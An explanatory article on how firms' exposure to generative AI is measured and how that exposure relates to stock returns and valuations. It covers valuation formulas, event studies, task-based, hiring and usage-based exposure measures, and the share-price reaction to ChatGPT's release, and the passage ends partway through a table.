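# Firms' exposure to generative AI: what it means for stock returns and valuations, and which firms capture the gains

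## How a new technology can change a firm's share price and its later returns

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material using patterns learned from very large collections of examples. It became widely known after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Economists have since tried to work out which listed companies stand to gain or lose from it, and how far share prices already reflect those gains and losses. Many regard it as a general-purpose technology, like steam power and electricity. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) list three features of such technologies: they are used across most of the economy, they keep improving, and they tend to lead to further inventions. They see early signs of all three in generative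 AI, but warn that productivity gains may not be immediate.

The kind of technology matters to shareholders because a share price depends on both the size of a firm's profits and how fast they grow. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a labour-saving invention that raises productivity once. Productivity growth speeds up while people install it, then falls back to its old rate, leaving output per hour permanently higher. General-purpose technologies affect growth for longer. For a single firm, the difference is between a one-time cut in costs and years of faster growth.

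### What a share is worth

A share gives its owner a claim on a firm's future payouts, such as dividends. Investors count a payout next year for less than the same sum today, so they discount it. If r is the yearly return they require for holding the share, a payout of D one year from now is worth D/(1 + r) today, a payout two years away is worth its amount divided by (1 + r)², and so on. The price is the sum of all these present values. When payouts grow at a constant rate g for ever, the endless sum collapses to

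P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout. This is the Gordon formula. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper for that year's economics prize to Eugene Fama, Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, gives it as the simplest case of a general rule: a price equals the expected discounted value of future payouts. Turned round, the formula reads r = D/P + g. An investor's expected return is the payout as a share of the price, plus growth.

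The required return r is the interest rate on a safe asset plus a risk premium, the extra return that investors expect, and on average earn, for bearing a risk. Only some risks carry a premium, because holding many shares protects an investor from one firm's bad luck but not from a risk that hits most firms together. The premium can be negative for a share that does well when investors are short of money, because it works like insurance and they will accept a return below the safe rate to hold it.

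A share with D = 5, r = 8% and g = 3% has a price of 5/0.05 = 100. If news about AI arrives just after someone buys the share at that price, other investors might react in several ways, as the table shows.

| What investors revise | New price | Return in the year of the news | Expected return in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 8% | 8% |
| Growth: g rises to 3.24% | 105 | 13% | 8% |
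| Risk: r rises to 8.25% | 95 | 3% | 8.25% |
| Risk: r falls to 7.75% | 105 | 13% | 7.75% |
| Both: g rises to 3.24%, r rises to 8.25% | 100 | 8% | 8.25% |

If investors come to expect faster growth, the price rises once, by about 5%, and anyone who buys at 105 can still expect only 8% a year. If AI instead makes the firm riskier, the price falls to about 95, and the lower price lets later buyers earn more. A higher valuation therefore doesn't imply a higher future return. The table also shows the price rising to 105 both when growth prospects improve and when risk falls, so a researcher who sees only the rise cannot tell which caused it.

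A permanent increase in growth of a quarter of a percentage point raises this firm's value by 5%. For a firm with the same payout and g = 6%, the price starts at 250 and the same revision adds about 14%. Small changes in expected growth therefore have a large effect on the share prices of firms whose value lies mostly in distant growth, as with many technology firms. The formula breaks down as g approaches r, and no firm grows at one rate for ever, so it is more useful for showing the direction of a price change than for valuing an actual company.

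AI can change D, g or r. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) describes two ways it could raise a firm's cash flow through its workforce. It may replace staff with something cheaper, or it may make them more productive. A one-time saving that lifted D from 5 to 5.25, with no change in growth, would also take the price to 105. The paper also allows for losses, since new entrants using the same tools may displace existing firms, which would lower D, g or both. The effect on r could also go either way. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reviews theoretical models in which the premium for technology risk is positive or negative, depending on the kind of technology shock and on investors' preferences.

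### Realised and expected returns

The realised return is what a shareholder earned over a past period. The expected return is what investors could reasonably anticipate at the start of that period. News causes the gap between them. A repricing is a one-time change in a share price when investors revise what they expect of the firm. In the table, the 13% realised return for the year is an 8% expected return plus a 5% repricing.

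Good and bad surprises should roughly cancel over a long enough period, so that the average realised return approaches the expected one, but they may not cancel over a few years. Suppose investors raise g by 0.24 points at the start of each of three successive years, because each year's AI models turn out better than they had thought. The share then returns 13 or 14% a year for three years, which would look in hindsight like a steady premium even though the expected return was 8% throughout.

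In *Dissecting Green Returns*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor found that shares in environmentally friendly American firms beat those in polluting firms in recent years, as worries about the climate strengthened. Yet they estimated that the green shares had lower expected returns. Investors had become unexpectedly keen on green shares, which pushed up their prices. Borri and her co-authors, who study returns from 2024 to early 2026, concede that something similar may have happened with AI. The higher returns they find on exposed shares could be compensation for risk, or could come from investors changing their view during those years of whose profits AI will raise and whose it will displace.

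### Three questions and their measures

A firm's exposure to AI is, roughly, how far the technology could change its costs, products or competition, whether or not the firm uses it. To judge whether exposure benefits shareholders, we can ask whether exposed firms' shares rose when the news came, whether they earn higher returns afterwards, and whether investors value them more highly than other firms. In the table, a rise in g leads to a gain at the news and a higher valuation, but not to higher returns afterwards. A rise in r leads only to higher returns afterwards.

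Researchers usually measure how share prices respond to news with an event study. According to MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, the method aims to measure an economic event's effect on the value of firms, and it assumes that rational investors build the effect into prices at once. The researcher uses data from before the event to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. If the share normally moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, but rises 3% on the day of the news while the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is 3% − 1.2% = 1.8%, the part not predicted by the share's usual relation to the market. Adding up the abnormal returns over the days around the event gives the estimated change in value.

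In a 1986 study of 88 American firms that announced their first dividends, reproduced by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, shares rose by about 5% around the announcement, with no significant abnormal return in the days before or after. The most notable exception to such quick adjustment is the drift in prices after earnings announcements. The dividend announcements fell on different dates, so unrelated news tended to average out. ChatGPT came out on one day for every firm, so studies of its release also pick up anything else that moved technology shares that fortnight.

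Researchers deal with part of this problem by comparing firms with one another. They sort shares by exposure and form a long-short portfolio, which buys the most exposed shares and sells short the least exposed (borrows them, sells them and buys them back later). Its return is the difference between the two groups' returns, so news that lifts all shares equally doesn't affect it. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang built such a portfolio, "Artificial Minus Human", which gained about 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to the current summary of their paper.

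Holding the same kind of portfolio for months or years after the sorting helps test whether exposed firms keep earning higher returns, but the test needs a long record. Suppose the portfolio's return has a standard deviation of 10% a year. After four years, the average yearly return has a standard error of 10/√4 = 5 percentage points, twenty times the quarter-point premium in the table. A short record can establish a very large premium, if one exists, but has almost no power to detect a modest one.

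Exposed shares may also earn more for reasons unrelated to AI, and researchers usually check for this with a factor model. The oldest version has one factor, the market, and implies that shares that swing more with the market should return more. Fama and Kenneth French found that this did badly at explaining which shares had earned more, and that a firm's size and its ratio of book value (the value of its assets in the accounts, less its debts) to market value did better. Dartmouth's *Description of Fama/French 5 Factors (2x3)* sets out the five-factor version. Its first factor is the market's return above that of Treasury bills. The other four are the returns on long-short portfolios: small firms minus big ones, high book-to-market firms minus low, firms with robust profits minus firms with weak ones, and firms that invest conservatively minus firms that invest aggressively. A researcher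 regresses the AI portfolio's returns on these five series, and the intercept, called alpha, is the average return they leave unexplained. An alpha may be a premium for AI risk, but it may also come from a risk the model omits, from mispricing, or from a run of surprises like the one described above. The factors also only describe past returns, and economists still disagree about why they earned what they did.

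A valuation measure divides a firm's price on a given date by another quantity, so it doesn't require data on returns. The price-earnings ratio divides the share price by yearly earnings per share. If the firm in the example earns 10 a share and pays out half, its ratio is 10, and either the rise in growth or the fall in risk raises it to 10.5. Tobin's q, named after the economist James Tobin, is a firm's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. According to Econlib, when q is below one, the market values assets at less than their replacement cost, which discourages new investment in similar ones.

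Nobody observes replacement cost directly, so researchers often use the book value of assets instead. This is a particular problem for AI, because accounts leave out much of the software, know-how and organisation that a firm builds for itself. A firm with a market value of 100 and book assets of 50 has a q of 2. If it also owns 40 of unrecorded intangible capital, the corrected figure is 100/90, or about 1.1. Peters and Taylor proposed such a correction, called "total q", in 2017. According to the online textbook section *Tobin's Q*, it adds knowledge capital (built up from past research spending) and organisational capital to the denominator. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang report that sectors with more exposed workforces have higher q. That alone is weak evidence about AI, because firms with many programmers and analysts tend to have few physical assets in the denominator.

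### Prices over the life of a technology

The answers to the three questions can also change as a technology spreads. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, model an economy with a large old sector and a tiny new one that tries out an invention. Nobody knows how much the invention will add to productivity, and people learn by watching the new sector. While that sector is small, the invention's failure would barely affect anyone's total wealth, so investors demand little extra return for the uncertainty. Good news about productivity raises the new firms' share prices, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the invention, which would expose everyone's wealth to the remaining uncertainty. As adoption becomes more likely, investors require higher returns and prices fall, most of all in the new sector. The result looks like a bubble, though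 every investor in the model is rational.

Pástor and Veronesi found the pattern in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index's sensitivity to the wider market doubled and its volatility tripled, and prices reached their low in 2002. They found similar signs in American railway shares around 1857. They also point to a selection effect, since historians study the technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time did not know which ones would. In the model, investors could not have predicted the fall.

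Shiller and others attribute such episodes to fads and overoptimism, and some evidence from the late 1990s is hard to explain rationally. Several companies sold part of an internet subsidiary on the stock market and kept the rest. At the subsidiary's share price, the parent's remaining stake was worth more than the entire parent, which implied that the parent's other business had a negative value. Limits on short selling helped this gap persist. The comparison needs no theory of r because it is between two claims on the same cash flows, but it shows mispricing only in those shares.

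In the worked example, overoptimistic investors might raise g to 3.24%, which lifts the price to 105, while growth stays at 3%. If they discover the mistake after a year, the price returns to its old path, and someone who bought at 105 earns about 3% that year instead of 8%. On the day of the news, this price rise looks the same as a justified one, and only the firm's later profits can show whether the rise was justified.

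## What "exposure to AI" means and how it is measured

An event study or a long-short portfolio starts from a ranking of firms by their exposure to AI, and researchers build that ranking in different ways. Some rate the tasks a firm's employees do. Others count its AI specialists or its patents, search what its managers tell investors, or infer its exposure from its share price. A firm can rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

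This is partly because the researchers ask different questions. An insurance company with thousands of claims clerks has high workforce exposure, meaning that generative AI could do or speed up a large share of its employees' tasks, even if the company bans chatbots. Once the clerks use a chatbot at work, the company has adopted AI. If it also hires machine-learning engineers to write its own claims software, it is investing in AI. A company that makes chips for AI may have few clerks, but its sales depend on the technology, which gives it high product exposure.

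Most measures of exposure give only the size of the possible change, not whether the firm will gain or lose. Researchers have to infer the direction from share prices, profits or other evidence. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses European banks' own estimates of borrowers' default risk.

### Workforce exposure

Eisfeldt and colleagues started their measure with O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. O*NET lists 19,265 tasks across 923 occupations and usually describes each task in one sentence. They gave every task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, along with the occupation's title, an explanation of the scoring categories and two worked examples. The categories come from earlier work by Eloundou and others with OpenAI.

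A task scores 1 (direct exposure) if ChatGPT would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. It scores 0.5 (indirect exposure) if ChatGPT alone would not do this but software built on top of it could. All other tasks score 0. For example, adjusting sales scripts (telemarketers) scores 1, reviewing financial transactions (food service managers) scores 0.5, and connecting heating equipment scores 0. The model classified 14% of tasks as directly exposed, 22% as indirectly exposed, and the remaining 64% as not exposed.

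The rest is averaging. An occupation's exposure is the sum of its task scores divided by the number of its tasks. A firm's exposure is the average over its occupations, weighted by how many of its employees work in each:

X(firm) = sum over occupations of [share of the firm's staff in the occupation × X(occupation)]

The staff shares come from Revelio Labs, a company that collects job titles and employers from LinkedIn and other online profiles. Eisfeldt and colleagues used staff counts from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and scored 2,518 listed American firms.

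Suppose a firm has 40% of its staff in an office and 60% in a warehouse, and each group has 20 tasks. In the office, 6 tasks are directly exposed and 8 indirectly, so the score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/20 = 0.5. In the warehouse only 4 tasks are exposed, all indirectly, so the score is (4 × 0.5)/20 = 0.1. The firm's exposure is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The score of 0.26 is only a rough measure of the share of this firm's work that AI could do, because it counts every task in an occupation equally, whether the task fills an hour a month or most of the day. The firm-level average also weights occupations by headcount rather than pay. If the office staff earn twice as much as the warehouse staff, they account for 57% of the wage bill, and weighting by pay would raise the score to about 0.33. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, so weighting by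 headcount probably understates the exposed share of the wage bill in many real firms.

The weight of 0.5 on indirect exposure is also a convention. The invented firm's exposure would be 0.12 with a weight of zero and 0.40 with a weight of one. Eisfeldt and colleagues got similar results with other weights, which makes sense because they mostly use the scores to rank firms. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

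On this measure, white-collar occupations average 40% exposure, compared with 9% for blue-collar and service occupations. Telemarketers, proofreaders and computer programmers are the most exposed, while about 17% of occupations, including stonemasons, score zero. Scores are highest for jobs that need analysis, whereas earlier waves of automation mostly affected routine office jobs and manual work.

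Firms differ much less than occupations do, because most firms employ a mixture of occupations. The average firm scores 35%, and the middle 80% of firms score between 27% and 44%. IBM and Intuit score high, but so does 3M, a manufacturer. Starbucks, Walmart and UPS are among the lowest-scoring large firms. Industry, even in fairly narrow categories, explains only 31% of the variation between firms. Researchers can therefore compare firms within an industry, whose share prices are affected by much of the same other news.

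Eisfeldt and colleagues had research assistants score a sample of the tasks, and their scores mostly agreed with the model's. Repeated runs of the model agreed with each other more often than the assistants agreed with one another. This shows that the scores are consistent, though the people and the model could still share a mistaken idea of what ChatGPT can do.

A bigger problem is that the scores describe a chatbot of the ChatGPT generation and the workforce of early 2022. In usage data that Borri and colleagues analysed, requests in which the model uses an outside tool, such as a search engine or a program, rose from almost no text in early 2024 to 52% of all text by April 2026. A model that can use such tools may well be able to do tasks that a chatbot could not speed up in 2022.

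Eisfeldt and colleagues also split each occupation's exposure into the part that comes from core tasks, the fundamental duties of the job, and the part that comes from supplemental tasks. They reason that AI is more likely to replace workers if it can do their core tasks, and more likely to help them if it takes over supplemental ones. Exposure comes mostly from core tasks for proofreaders and web developers, and mostly from supplemental tasks for financial managers and pharmacy aides. Two firms that both score 0.35 could therefore face quite different prospects, depending on which kind of task is exposed.

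### Products, and what managers say about them

Workforce exposure leaves out what a firm sells. Eisfeldt and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, whose share price more than doubled in early 2023 because it supplies the chips for training AI models, not because of the tasks its staff do. To separate the two kinds of exposure, they used four proxies for product exposure. Two came from firms' annual reports: a classification of AI-related business models and a count of AI keywords. The others were a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to benefit from AI and the share of a firm's workers with AI skills. The last of these measures investment, so the categories overlap even within one paper.

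Other researchers measure exposure using earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. *Artificial intelligence and European firms* (Steffensen et al., 2026), written for the European Central Bank (ECB), does this for companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European shares. According to EconoTimes' *European firms with AI exposure earn higher stock returns, ECB finds* (2026), the calls run from the start of 2017 to the middle of 2026. The paper counts a firm as exposed when its calls link AI to infrastructure, products, or improvements in operations and productivity. About 75% of the calls that mentioned AI discussed new products or growth, and 50% discussed productivity. Technology firms were already talking about AI products in 2017, while other sectors mostly started talking about productivity after ChatGPT's release.

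This method improves on task scores by covering products as well as staff and by changing every quarter. A language model can also sort mentions of AI by kind. In *Verba volant, transcripta manent*, Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo (2025) did this for S&P 500 firms, separating mentions of AI as an opportunity, as something the firm had adopted, and as a risk. After ChatGPT's release, the balance shifted towards adoption.

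But managers are speaking to investors, so they have an obvious reason to talk up AI when investors are keen on it. The asset manager Mirova summarises a study of 6,163 call transcripts from 2,015 firms, in which the share of calls that discussed generative AI rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon after ChatGPT came out. Firms' prospects can't have changed 27-fold in that time, so much of the jump must reflect greater attention to AI, and some of it may have come from analysts who started asking about it. The talk still tracks exposure to some degree, because the same study found more of it at firms with greater labour exposure and more customer operations, where one would expect chatbots to matter.

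The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity improvements on their calls, although its effects aren't clear in economy-wide data. The firms' explanations and the economy-wide data could both be accurate if early gains are real but small. Studies of share returns face a further difficulty because a rising share price may itself lead managers to talk about AI. A firm that AI threatens may also prefer not to raise the subject, so silence on a call is weak evidence that a firm is unexposed.

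### What firms actually do

Hiring is harder to fake than talk. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured AI investment by the share of a firm's employees who work on AI. To avoid writing the list of AI skills themselves, they let about 180 million American job advertisements supply it. For each of roughly 15,000 skills, they calculated

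w(skill) = advertisements that ask for the skill and also mention core AI terms / all advertisements that ask for the skill

where the core terms are artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9. Data modelling scores 0.04 and Microsoft Office 0.003. An advertisement's score is the average over the skills it asks for, and they counted the job as AI-related if the average was above 0.1.

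A job advertisement that asks for TensorFlow, data modelling and Microsoft Office has an average score of about 0.31, well above the cut-off. One that asks for TensorFlow and nine skills as ordinary as Microsoft Office averages 0.09 and is excluded, although the work might be the same. Babina and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15, and their results held.

They then took the 67 skills with the strongest link to AI and searched for them in a collection of résumés covering 535 million people worldwide. An employee counts as an AI worker in a given year if the terms appear in the job's title or description, or in patents, publications or awards from around that time. They prefer this version because a job advertisement may not lead to a hire, and because a firm that buys an AI start-up gains specialists without advertising for them.

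The two versions come from separate data but are meant to measure the same thing. The rank correlation between them rose from 0.27 in 2010 to 0.48 in 2018, where 1 would mean that they put firms in exactly the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. Among firms of similar size, industry and location, it was 0.50 in 2018. Babina and colleagues regard this as high, and it is respectable for noisy data on a rare kind of worker. Still, many firms must rank quite differently in the two versions.

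AI workers were 0.29% of employees at listed American firms in 2018, up from 0.04% in 2007, but at the median firm their share didn't rise between 2010 and 2018. The measure therefore mostly distinguishes a small group of heavy investors from everyone else. It also ends four years before ChatGPT. In 2018 a firm usually needed specialists to use AI, whereas the clerks in the insurance company need only a subscription. Babina and colleagues found much the same results when they added purchases of outside AI software to their measure, but this check covers only the tools of the time.

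Patents identify a different group, the firms that invent AI technology. Babina and colleagues left technology firms out of their main sample to study companies that use AI, and they cite Alderucci and others, whose work on AI patents covers the inventors. Patents are public and detailed, but they appear late. Acharya, Shao and Xu note in *AI and Productivity* that a patent usually takes two to three years to be granted, so they stopped their sample of American patents in 2021. An invention that a firm filed in the spring of 2023 would therefore show up in 2025 or 2026. Patents also miss the software that many firms keep secret. Acharya and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI also produced more patents of other kinds, so a count of AI patents would miss some of the effects of using it.

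Their own measure, the most direct of all, uses a commercial database of which technology products American firms have installed at each site, and when. A firm becomes an adopter in the year of its first recorded AI product, so they can compare it before and after adoption with firms that hadn't yet adopted. They criticise task scores for capturing only potential exposure and giving no date of adoption, and job advertisements for missing firms that already employ people with the right skills. But an installation record doesn't show how much anyone uses the product, and the database is unlikely to include employees' private chatbot accounts. The data company also gathers some of its information from job advertisements, so their measure partly relies on a source they criticise.

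Surveys can ask how intensively firms use AI. Lopez-Garcia (2026), in the ECB blog post *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, examined this for the euro area. According to Menzani's newspaper report on the analysis, *ECB*, 70% of firms were using AI in the last four months of 2025, but only 7% were using it intensively. A study that counts every user as an adopter would therefore describe a very different set of firms from one that counts only intensive users.

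Adoption and investment are only partly linked in surveys as well. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of euro-area firms that covered both. Firms that already use AI plan to devote a larger share of their investment to it than non-users do. But firms with stock-market or venture-capital backing lead at the early stages of adoption, while privately owned firms dominate at the more advanced ones. Research that relies on share prices necessarily leaves out those private firms.

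### AI beta

Borri and colleagues look at which firms' shares rise in weeks when people's use of AI grows quickly, rather than judging tasks, staff or words. Their usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than four hundred AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, it handled 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

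For each week they calculate the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in the number of active users, and put the three series on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then combine them into one index, the AI factor:

AI = 0.665 × token growth + 0.559 × spending growth + 0.496 × user growth

The weights come from a principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of the series that captures the most of their joint movement, here 56.5%. If tokens grow one standard deviation faster than usual in some week, spending grows half a standard deviation faster, and users grow at their usual pace, the factor is about 0.94.

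For each share they then run the regression

share's return = α + β(AI) × AI + β(market) × market's return + error

over the 13 weeks up to the current one, with both returns measured above the safe interest rate. The coefficient β(AI) is the firm's AI beta. A value of 0.01 means that when the factor is one unit higher, the share tends to return one percentage point more that week than its usual relation to the market would suggest. They repeat the calculation every week, so a firm's AI beta can change as investors change their minds.

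An AI beta, unlike a task score, can be negative, so it shows the direction of a firm's exposure. AppLovin, which sells advertising software to mobile app makers, has the highest average AI beta in the S&P 500, and the vaccine company Moderna has the lowest. Expedia and the power company NRG Energy also have some of the highest betas. Retail has the highest average of any industry, and the average for high technology is close to zero.

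Thirteen weeks of data is very little for a regression with three coefficients. Shares in the top and bottom fifths by AI beta have weekly returns with a standard deviation of about 8%. This gives the estimated response to a one-standard-deviation rise in the AI factor a standard error of roughly two percentage points, while the average response in those groups is only about three points, up or down. Shares in the middle groups are about half as volatile, as we would expect if chance pushed many volatile shares to the two ends of the ranking. It can't be all chance, since AI betas do help to predict later returns, but an individual company's AI beta in any one week means little. Averages over two years, like those for AppLovin and Moderna, are more reliable.

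OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's AI use, and Borri and colleagues warn that its customers probably overrepresent developers and other sophisticated users. Some of the growth in its use must also come from customers it wins from other services. Because AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, the regression's market term absorbs some of the effect of AI news common to all firms.

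### Four difficult cases

The table gives the readings one would expect for four typical firms from the way each measure works.

| Firm | Workforce exposure | AI staff and patents | Earnings calls | AI beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Depends on the mix of engineers and factory staff | High | Much talk of AI, as infrastructure | Either sign |
| Call-centre firm | Very high | Low | Talk of productivity, perhaps little about lost clients | Either sign |
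| Software vendor | High | High | Talk of new products | Either sign |
| Law firm | High | Low | Usually none | None without listed shares |

AMD, which sells AI chips, has one of the most negative AI betas in the S&P 500, even though a boom in AI means more orders for chip makers. ON Semiconductor's AI beta is also among the most negative. One possible reason is that AMD's shares respond to news about orders and competitors, which may not arrive in the weeks when OpenRouter's customers use more tokens. Another is the market term, since a chip maker's good news tends to lift the whole index. Either way, earnings calls or product lists would be a better way to identify AI's suppliers.

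A workforce score near the top could mean that the call-centre firm will save a lot on wages, or equally that its clients will buy a chatbot and cancel the contract. Only a measure of product exposure that includes competition would distinguish the two cases. Software vendors have a milder form of the same problem, because programmers are among the most exposed workers and AI may be a feature of the product, a rival to it, or both.

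Legal work is among the most exposed in the task scores, but law firms are usually partnerships with no share price or earnings calls. Studies of listed companies therefore capture legal work only through the lawyers those companies employ. Studying law firms themselves would require surveys or installation records.

Moderna would rank near the top of a list of "AI firms" based on their use of AI, but at the bottom of one based on AI beta. Babina and colleagues cite it as a firm that put AI to work, since its algorithms helped it make the first dose of its COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days. Its AI beta, however, is the lowest in the S&P 500. Both can be true because a firm can use AI well while its share price falls for other reasons, such as weaker demand for vaccines.

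### How little the measures agree

Borri and colleagues tested the agreement more systematically, for occupations. They calculated each occupation's market-implied exposure by averaging the AI betas of the firms and industries that employ it, weighted by employment. They compared this with five existing measures, including Eisfeldt and colleagues' scores for core and supplemental tasks. Its correlation with each was below 0.08 in absolute value, and the five together explained less than 2% of the variation in market-implied exposure between occupations.

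Even the task-based measures differed in how they correlated with market-implied exposure. Occupations with higher GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and others had slightly higher market-implied exposure. Occupations that scored higher on a measure based on human abilities, or on one based on the text of AI patents, had lower market-implied exposure. The scores of Eisfeldt and colleagues were not significantly correlated with market-implied exposure.

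The relation may be weak partly because the AI betas are noisy, and averaging over industries blurs them further, since a receptionist and an engineer at similar firms get similar figures. The dates also differ, because most of the task scores describe what AI could do by early 2023, while the betas cover 2024 to 2026. But even with perfect measures, the correlation could be low if investors expected half of the highly exposed occupations to belong to firms that gain from AI and half to firms that lose, because positive and negative betas would cancel out. Comparing the task scores with the size of the betas, ignoring their sign, would help check this. If exposed occupations had larger betas in both directions, the task scores would be measuring how strongly AI could affect firms, and the betas would show whether investors expect those firms to gain or lose.

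The 2% applies to occupations, and the overlap between firms could be higher or lower. Still, it is a good reason not to treat two studies of "AI exposure" as tests of the same claim. If one study finds that exposed shares did well and another finds that they didn't, they may have ranked different firms as most exposed. The same caution applies when studies agree. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that exposed firms, meaning those whose staff did many tasks that a chatbot could speed up, gained value after ChatGPT's release. Borri and colleagues also found that exposed firms earned higher returns, but they defined exposed firms as those whose shares had recently risen in weeks of fast growth in AI use. No one has shown how much the two groups overlap, so they could be largely different companies.

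## The revaluation of exposed firms after ChatGPT's release

The "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio built by Eisfeldt and colleagues gained almost 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They attribute the gain to investors expecting exposed firms to save on labour costs. The evidence for the gain is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, and a good deal of other economic news came out in the same two weeks.

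### Five portfolios over eleven trading days

Eisfeldt and colleagues sorted shares into five portfolios as of November 29, 2022, the day before the release, by workforce exposure, their score for how many of a firm's tasks a chatbot could speed up. They set the cut-off scores using only firms on the New York Stock Exchange, so that the many small companies on other exchanges wouldn't affect the boundaries, and then applied them to all the shares. They weighted the shares in each portfolio by market value. They called the most exposed portfolio "Artificial" and the least exposed "Human".

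Their window runs from November 30 to December 14, or 11 trading days. They based its length on the number of Twitter messages mentioning ChatGPT or GPT, which passed 100,000 a day within a few days of the release and was still about 50,000 two weeks later. A longer window gives investors more time to work out which firms the news affects, but it also includes more unrelated news.

A portfolio's abnormal return is the difference between its actual return and the return expected from how it had moved with the market, or with the five Fama-French factors, over the previous six months. The table gives the average abnormal return per day, in per cent.

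| Portfolio | Adjusted for the market | Adjusted for five factors | Five factors, technology sectors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (least exposed) | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Second | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Artificial (most exposed) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Artificial Minus Human | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The gap of 0.44% a day between the Artificial and Human portfolios adds up to 4.9% over eleven days, or 5.0% with compounding. Gains in exposed firms account for only about half of this. The Artificial portfolio gained about 2.3% more than its usual relation to the market would predict, and the Human portfolio lost about 2.6% by the same measure. The three portfolios in between moved little and in no regular order, so the result mostly describes the two ends of the ranking.

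Eisfeldt and colleagues also ran a regression across 2,085 individual firms. Firms with exposure scores one standard deviation higher (about 8 percentage points) had abnormal returns about 1.7 percentage points higher, on average, over the window. Exposure explained only 5% of the variation in returns between firms.

### Were investors pricing labour or AI products?

The five-factor adjustment lowers the total gain from 4.9% to about 3.9%. About a fifth of the original gain therefore reflects broader price movements among the kinds of shares in the portfolios, such as those of growing firms with few book assets. Controlling for firms' size, Tobin's q, profitability, debt, physical assets and employees per unit of capital barely changed the regression result.

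Exposed firms may have gained simply because investors were buying companies that sell AI. Such companies employ many programmers, so they also score high on workforce exposure. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Broadcom are among the 15 highest scorers of the 100 largest American firms. Eisfeldt and colleagues tried several ways to separate workforce exposure from exposure through selling AI.

They first ranked firms within industries, so banks, for example, were compared only with other banks. They used thirds instead of fifths because some industries have few firms. The long-short return was 0.31% a day, almost the same as the 0.30% from thirds of the whole market. It was also 0.31% under a second industry classification, based on how firms describe their products in annual reports. With the five-factor adjustment, the two within-industry returns were 0.30% and 0.23%, both still significant.

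They then left out the information sector and professional, scientific and technical services. This removes Microsoft, which matters a great deal in a value-weighted portfolio. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time, accounted for roughly $1.8 trillion of the Artificial portfolio's total value of about $10.2 trillion, according to *AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2024). The result hardly changed, as the last column of the table shows. But the official industry codes classify Nvidia, Qualcomm, Broadcom and AMD as manufacturers, so the companies that most obviously profit from selling AI equipment stay in the sample.

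The regressions with four proxies for product exposure account for chip makers better, because one proxy, Goldman Sachs's list of likely beneficiaries, includes semiconductor firms. Firms on that list had abnormal returns 4.1 percentage points higher than others in their industries. Keyword counts and the share of AI-skilled workers also predicted gains, but a language model's classification of business models did not. Including all four proxies lowered the coefficient on workforce exposure from 0.29 to 0.18, which is barely significant at the 5% level. Each standard deviation of workforce exposure was still associated with abnormal returns about 1.4 points higher.

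The drop of about two fifths may have come partly from the smaller sample, since only 1,374 firms had data on every proxy, down from 2,080 in the simpler regression. The Goldman Sachs list is also a demanding control, because the bank drew it up in August 2023, after AI shares had risen, so it partly selects firms for having done well. On this evidence, product exposure could explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

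Some industries also went against the average. In the 2023 version of the paper, more exposed firms in real estate and rental did significantly worse than less exposed ones. Financial firms as a group lost value, although the more exposed among them beat the less exposed.

### The case for labour substitution

In that first version, Eisfeldt and colleagues took no position on whether generative AI would replace workers or make them more productive. In the later version, they argue that replacement explains the gain. They base this on their distinction between core tasks, where AI is more likely to replace workers, and supplemental tasks, where it is more likely to help them.

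O*NET classes a task as core if it is rated highly enough for both relevance and importance to the occupation. Preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for architects, and those who can use a chatbot for it have more time for clients. Eisfeldt and colleagues therefore predicted that demand would fall for workers whose exposure came from core tasks and rise for those whose exposure came from supplemental tasks. For the average occupation, 77% of exposure comes from core tasks.

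They tested this with job advertisements from January 2022 to August 2023 and a government wage survey up to October 2023. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change after ChatGPT's release in more exposed occupations minus the change in less exposed ones, so a hiring slowdown that hits all occupations equally cancels out. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure.

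| Outcome | All exposed occupations | Exposure only from core tasks | Exposure only from supplemental tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | −8% | −14% | +8% |
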